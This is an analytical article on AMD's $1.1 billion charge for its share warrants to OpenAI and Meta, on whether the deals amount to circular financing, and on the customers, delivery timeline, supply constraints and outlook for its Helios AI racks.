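AMD recorded a $1.1 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for its warrants to OpenAI and Meta. AMD stated in its quarterly filing that none of the shares had yet vested or become exercisable when the quarter ended on 26 September, as reported in International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

The exact charge was $1,097 million, or 66 cents per share. Citing AMD's report, Colliander explains that the company revalues the warrants every quarter and that their value depends mainly on AMD's share price. The charge appeared this quarter because deliveries under the agreements had begun, and there was no comparable charge in the previous quarter.

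A rising share price can create a cost for AMD. As a simplified example, suppose that AMD's accounts include a promise to issue a customer 1 million shares for almost nothing. At $400 a share, the promise is worth about $400 million. If the price rises to $500, the promise is worth $100 million more, and AMD records the increase as a charge, although no cash leaves the company.

The charge is less than 1% of what the shares under both warrants were worth in early November, so AMD has yet to deduct most of the potential cost from its profits. Hu told analysts to expect larger revaluations in future quarters. A fall in the share price would reduce the value of each promised share, but AMD will presumably have to count more of them as deliveries increase.

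AMD's "adjusted" profit excludes the charge. Adjusted earnings were $2.09 per share in the third quarter, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting rules. In 2025, Hu said the OpenAI deal would be "highly accretive" to adjusted earnings per share, meaning it would raise them considerably. An investor who checks that forecast against adjusted earnings will not see the effect of the revaluations. But once OpenAI and Meta receive shares, AMD will divide its profit among more shares, which will lower adjusted earnings per share too. AMD expects to say more about the timing during 2027.

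### Is AMD paying for its own sales?

Critics call deals like this circular because AI companies are becoming each other's customers, suppliers and investors at the same time. If a supplier gives its customers something valuable in return for orders, its sales may exaggerate how much customers want the product. Colliander points to similar deals by other chip companies. Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

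OpenAI's warrant supports part of this criticism. In it, AMD and OpenAI agreed that the warrant was "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement, and that they would treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes. AMD is therefore using shares to give OpenAI back part of the price of its chips.

The discount could be very large. At $600 a share, OpenAI's full allocation would be worth $96 billion, or 65 to 78% of the estimated $122 billion to $147 billion cost of 6 gigawatts of Helios racks. Even at $484, it would be worth 53 to 63% of that cost.

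The shares' value could also exceed AMD's profit on the hardware. According to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a Chinese report on AMD's earnings call, the company's adjusted gross margin, the percentage of sales left after direct production costs, was 56% in the third quarter. If AMD received the full price of the racks and earned the same margin on them, its gross profit would be $69 billion to $82 billion, less than the $96 billion in shares. The estimate is rough because prices and margins will change over several generations, but it suggests that profits from OpenAI's orders alone may not compensate AMD's shareholders for the shares they give up.

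AMD defends the deal by saying it gives up shares only as OpenAI buys GPUs and AMD's share price reaches the targets. The discount is a fixed number of shares, so it becomes this expensive only if AMD becomes much more valuable. At $100 a share, the 160 million shares would be worth $16 billion. AMD also expects benefits beyond OpenAI's payments. The companies share technical expertise and work together on hardware and software, and a large deployment at OpenAI could persuade other customers that AMD's systems work.

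The purchase condition protects AMD well, because OpenAI or its partners must pay for a full gigawatt of hardware before any shares vest. AMD's investment in Anthropic and its $1 billion investment in Meta (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*) are closer to the usual picture of circular financing, because AMD gives those customers cash.

The share-price condition is weaker protection, because AMD's shares can rise for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, such as the strong growth in demand for AMD's server processors in 2026. The shares passed $600 days after a quarter in which OpenAI had earned no shares. If that brief rise was enough to meet the final target, the price condition no longer protects shareholders.

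The wider benefits are hard to measure. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives had helped some sales but that customers' unmet demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. Meta's order is weak evidence for this view because Meta received a warrant of the same size. Orders from customers who received neither shares nor investment would be better evidence.

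The deal could become more circular after the first tranche vests, because OpenAI can sell those shares and spend the money on more AMD hardware. If the shares vest evenly, OpenAI would earn 26.7 million per gigawatt, worth $12.9 billion at a share price of $484. That would cover more than half the cost of the next gigawatt of Helios racks. The cash would come from the investors who buy the AMD shares from OpenAI, and AMD's existing shareholders would own a smaller percentage of the company.

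The critics are therefore right that AMD is paying for part of its own sales. The sales are still real, since AMD delivers hardware and receives cash for it, but they don't show how much OpenAI would have bought at full price.

### Who bears the cost?

| Outcome | What OpenAI receives | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI buys 6 gigawatts and meets its other conditions, and AMD's shares reach every target | All 160 million shares | AMD's existing shareholders, through dilution |
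| OpenAI buys 6 gigawatts, but AMD's shares miss some targets | Only the tranches whose targets AMD met | OpenAI, which gets a smaller discount |
| OpenAI stops after the first gigawatt | At most the first tranche | AMD, if it has prepared for larger orders |
| AMD's shares fall after OpenAI has received and sold its shares | The money from the sale | AMD's shareholders, who own less of a company that is worth less |
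| OpenAI can't pay for the first gigawatt | No shares | AMD, or a third party that bought racks for OpenAI |

In the first outcome, dilution leaves shareholders worse off only if AMD would have been worth more per share without the deal, which nobody can observe directly.

If OpenAI stops buying early, AMD keeps most of the shares but may have too much inventory and manufacturing capacity. Its inventory had already reached $11.5 billion by the end of the third quarter, mostly because it was preparing for data-centre orders. AMD could sell spare Helios racks to other customers, but perhaps at lower prices, especially if OpenAI stopped because demand for AI computing had fallen.

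If a cloud company buys a gigawatt of racks for OpenAI, AMD gets paid and the purchase counts towards OpenAI's warrant, but the cloud company depends on years of rent from OpenAI to recover what it spent. If OpenAI later stops paying, it could keep the shares it has already received, while the cloud company is left with the racks and any debt it took on to buy them.

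## Who else has ordered Helios, and is it arriving on time?

Meta, Anthropic, Oracle and Microsoft have committed to Helios, in addition to OpenAI. The deals with OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic cover up to 14 gigawatts, but AMD has disclosed binding orders for only two gigawatts, one each from OpenAI and Meta. Deliveries began in the third quarter of 2026, within the period AMD had promised, but a complete gigawatt is probably still months away.

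| Customer | Announced size | Start date given | Binding amount disclosed | Shares or investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | First gigawatt | Warrant for AMD shares |
| Meta | Up to 6 GW | Second half of 2026 | First "gigawatt equivalent" | Warrant for AMD shares, and $1 billion from AMD |
| Anthropic | Up to 2 GW | First half of 2027 | None | Up to $5 billion from AMD |
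| Oracle | 50,000 GPUs, about 0.16 GW | Third quarter of 2026 | None | None announced |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None | None announced |

### Meta's custom chip

When Meta signed its agreement in February 2026, AMD (2026) said the first deployment would use a custom GPU based on the MI450 architecture and adapted to Meta's workloads.

According to Shan and colleagues, most of Meta's order is for a much smaller chip than the standard MI455X. It has four compute dies instead of eight, and six memory stacks instead of twelve. Each stack has eight layers instead of twelve. If each layer has the same capacity as in the standard chip, each GPU has 144 GB of memory, a third of the MI455X's.

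Meta's infrastructure teams chose this design for recommendation systems, which pick the posts and advertisements each user sees. It gives each GPU a larger share of a server processor, but it is poorly suited to large language models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the AMD deal would help deliver "personal superintelligence", a goal that seems at odds with a chip of this kind. Shan and colleagues report that TBD Lab, Meta's group for advanced AI models, had no say in the decision and doesn't want the system. They also expect AMD to sell much less to Meta unless Meta switches to the standard chip. Meta's commitment to the first gigawatt is binding, so mainly the other five are at risk.

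AMD is also investing $1 billion in Meta's share offering, far less than the $20 billion to $24 billion that a gigawatt of standard Helios racks would cost at the reported price.

### Anthropic, Oracle and Microsoft

Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X GPUs in Helios racks. AMD promised that deployment of the first gigawatt will begin in the first half of 2027. Filling a gigawatt takes more than 4,000 racks, so deployment could finish much later than it starts. *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026) goes further than AMD in its summary, which has the first gigawatt arriving in that half.

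AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic "in the future", without giving a date or a share price. OpenAI's warrant lets it acquire AMD shares, whereas here AMD would pay cash for shares in its customer. Two gigawatts of Helios racks would cost about $41 billion to $49 billion, so the investment could cover 10 to 12% of the bill. AMD would keep the Anthropic shares, so if they hold their value, the investment would cost it less than a discount. But if demand for AI fell sharply, AMD could lose money on the shares and lose orders at the same time.

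In October 2025, Oracle announced that it would install 50,000 MI450-series GPUs starting in the third quarter of 2026, and more from 2027. The first 50,000 would fill about 694 racks and draw 156 to 170 megawatts.

Microsoft has not said how many racks it will buy. Constellation Research's *Anthropic to deploy AMD Helios in strategic pact* (2026) says Microsoft's Azure cloud business has a partnership similar to Anthropic's. Shan and colleagues believe that OpenAI will be the main user of Azure's Helios racks. If they are right, Microsoft's purchases could count towards OpenAI's 6 gigawatts, so adding the two orders together could count the same racks twice.

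Oracle and Microsoft are the only large customers without a known warrant or investment from AMD, so their orders should be the best evidence that companies want Helios at full price, though some of that demand may come from OpenAI, which has a warrant. Microsoft may be buying for OpenAI, and Oracle rents it large amounts of computing.

AMD's July launch announcement, *AAI 2026* (2026), lists four other Helios customers without order sizes or dates: the Saudi AI company HUMAIN and the cloud companies TensorWave, Vultr and Cirrascale. It also lists HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro, but as companies that will build and sell the racks.

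Orders for the MI430X are separate. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, has chosen that chip for LUMI-AI, a scientific supercomputer planned for the second half of 2027.

### The dispute over a delay

AMD unveiled Helios in June 2025 and planned to release it in 2026. AMD had never shipped a rack-scale system, and *AMD Advancing AI* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) points out that the MI355X, which AMD launched at the same event, was not one either. In November 2025 Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts that AMD would start deploying OpenAI's first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*.

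On 16 February 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast a delay. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) expected engineering samples and low-volume production in the second half of 2026. They expected mass production and the "first production tokens", meaning output from a system in regular service, not a test, only by the second quarter of 2027 because of "manufacturing delays".

Anush Elangovan, AMD's corporate vice president for software development, replied on X that the assessment was "still wrong" and that AMD was "On target for 2H 2026", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*.

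SemiAnalysis and Elangovan disagreed less than it seemed. SemiAnalysis also expected the first racks in the second half of 2026. Its main claim was about mass production, for which Elangovan's reply gave no date.

The Next Platform (2026) found the forecast puzzling because AMD had not mentioned a delay in its results a few weeks earlier. It argued that such a delay would be important enough that concealing it would get AMD into trouble with the US securities regulator. This is a good reason to doubt that AMD was hiding a delay it knew about, but AMD's own schedule could still have been too optimistic.

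AMD kept to its dates over the following months. In May, Su said AMD had begun sending MI450 samples to its main customers and would increase production shipments in the second half of the year, according to Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs & Also Engaged With Customers*. TechFinitive's *AMD's Dr Lise Su announces strong demand for Helios as production begins* (2026) quotes her as saying at the July launch that deliveries would start at the end of the third quarter and ramp up in the fourth.

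Two days after the launch, Shan and colleagues reported that rack production was rising slowly and that the cable assemblies at the back of the rack were unreliable. They still expected Vera Rubin to reach large-scale use before Helios.

On 3 November, Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running. HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others would begin shipping racks in the fourth quarter.

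AMD therefore met its own target for starting deliveries. SemiAnalysis's date for the first production tokens looks about two quarters too late if some of those racks are already running production workloads. Su said that customers were running "their latest models and workloads" on Helios, which could mean public services or internal trials. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing its early systems.

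It isn't yet clear whether the forecast about mass production is right. A few racks at each of five customers would fit SemiAnalysis's "low volume" description, but several hundred would not, and AMD hasn't said which is closer to the actual number.

### From the first chip to a finished gigawatt

Much of the disagreement comes from using "shipping" for several different milestones.

| Milestone | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
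|---|---|---|
| First samples | A small number of working GPUs | Reached by May |
| Volume GPU shipments | A steady supply of finished GPUs | Began in the third quarter |
| First running racks | Complete racks, installed and working | Five customers by 3 November |
| Volume rack shipments | Many racks assembled and tested each week | AMD expects a large increase in the fourth quarter |
| A finished gigawatt | 4,100 to 4,400 racks, with buildings, power and cooling | No customer has announced one |

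A GPU can leave the factory months before a customer can use it. A rack builder first has to fit it into a tray, assemble and test the rack, and deliver it to a data centre that has enough power and coolant. AMD can therefore report volume shipments of the MI455X while customers have only a few working racks.

The last milestone matters most for the share warrants, because OpenAI's first tranche vests only after AMD has delivered a whole gigawatt.

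AMD doesn't publish unit sales for Helios, so outsiders have to estimate them from its revenue.

### Results and outlook

AMD's revenue in the third quarter was $13.377 billion, 45% more than a year earlier. Its data-centre business brought in $8.546 billion, up 97%, according to 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*.

Helios probably contributed little to that growth, because Su had said in July that deliveries would start only at the end of the quarter. In November she told analysts that sales of server processors to both cloud companies and other businesses had more than doubled. The data-centre business as a whole grew by 97%, so sales of AI hardware must have grown by less than that, although they also set a record.

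The fourth quarter will be a better test. AMD expects total revenue of $17 billion, give or take 3%. Analysts had expected $16.23 billion, according to 박. AMD also expects its AI hardware to bring in more revenue than its server processors for the first time, 东方财富网 reported from the earnings call.

These forecasts allow a rough estimate of how many racks AMD could deliver. If its other businesses again bring in about $4.8 billion, the data-centre business would have to bring in about $12.2 billion. If AI hardware accounts for 60% of that, or $7.3 billion, and all of it comes from Helios racks at the reported $5 million to $5.5 million each, AMD would deliver about 1,300 to 1,500 racks in the quarter, totalling roughly a third of a gigawatt. These would be divided among at least five customers.

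The real number could be lower because AMD still sells the MI355X and other AI chips. It could also be higher, since AMD receives only part of the price of a rack that another company builds. Even so, AMD is unlikely to finish OpenAI's or Meta's first gigawatt in 2026.

For 2027, AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% and its server processor revenue to double. Three months earlier, it had forecast server growth of more than 70%. It has also raised its AI hardware forecast, without publishing a figure, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects Data Center Above 80% of Revenue in 2027* (2026).

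Some coverage of the November call mentions roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments in 2027. According to Kovar, an analyst used that number in a question, and the answer he quotes from Su neither confirms nor corrects it. It would match the first gigawatt each for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, though AMD will have delivered part of OpenAI's and Meta's by the end of 2026.

Three gigawatts would take about 12,200 to 13,300 standard racks, or around 35 a day. The quarterly average would be more than twice the estimate above for the fourth quarter of 2026.

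### What could slow deliveries

AMD says demand exceeds supply. Su told analysts that the company was working with suppliers to get enough wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips), substrates, advanced packaging and memory. By November it had secured more supply than it had in August.

Helios competes for wafers with AMD's Venice server processors. TSMC makes both Venice and the MI455X's compute dies on its 2-nanometre process, which is new and in short supply. If Venice sells as well as AMD expects, the company may have to choose which product gets the next batch of wafers.

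Packaging is a second constraint. The MI455X package covers 5.5 times the largest area a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, so each one takes up a lot of TSMC's packaging capacity. A fault late in the process can also waste many good dies.

Memory may be even harder to secure. At twelve stacks per GPU, 3 gigawatts of MI455Xs would need about 11 million stacks of HBM4. AMD's stacks run more slowly than those in Nvidia's Rubin, so AMD can use parts that Nvidia would reject. The MI450X uses fewer but faster stacks, which reduces this advantage. AMD expects its adjusted gross margin to fall from 56% to about 55% in the fourth quarter, and rising memory prices may be part of the reason.

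Even with enough chips, the racks are slow to build. Each rack has six switch trays, and in each tray 1,728 cables connect the switch chips to the connectors at the back, according to Shan and colleagues. That is 10,368 cables per rack. Each compute tray can hold up to 12 more cables, packed in beside the coolant tubes and power lines. Any of these cables can fail during assembly. To build 35 racks a day, workers would have to fit about 363,000 switch cables daily.

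Nvidia had trouble with similar cables in its previous racks and removed them from the compute trays of Vera Rubin. By the time Nvidia announced the change, AMD could no longer redesign Helios to match. This is the most concrete support for SemiAnalysis's view that mass production will take longer than AMD suggests.

Customers also need somewhere to put the racks and money to pay for them. When an analyst asked whether they would have enough land and financing for 2027, Su said that AMD had planned the deployments with its customers and that "we know where the GPUs are going". In the answer Kovar quotes, she discusses land, power and buildings but not financing. Financing is most uncertain for OpenAI and Anthropic, because AI developers depend heavily on outside investors to fund their computing.

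### The MI500

AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028. The MI500 will go into a new rack system, Helios 500, with new server processors and network cards.

Shan and colleagues expect the MI500's scale-up network to connect 256 GPUs across three racks, compared with 72 in one rack today. The longer distances would probably require something other than today's copper cables, possibly optical connections. AMD would therefore face a harder cabling problem soon after solving its current one.

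Su said in November that AMD was working with several leading AI developers to adapt the MI500 to deployments of several gigawatts each. The OpenAI and Meta agreements cover more than one generation of GPUs, so much of their remaining 10 gigawatts could use the MI500 or its successors. If Helios production doesn't reach full speed until mid-2027, some customers may wait for the newer system, and AMD would have less time to sell the current one.
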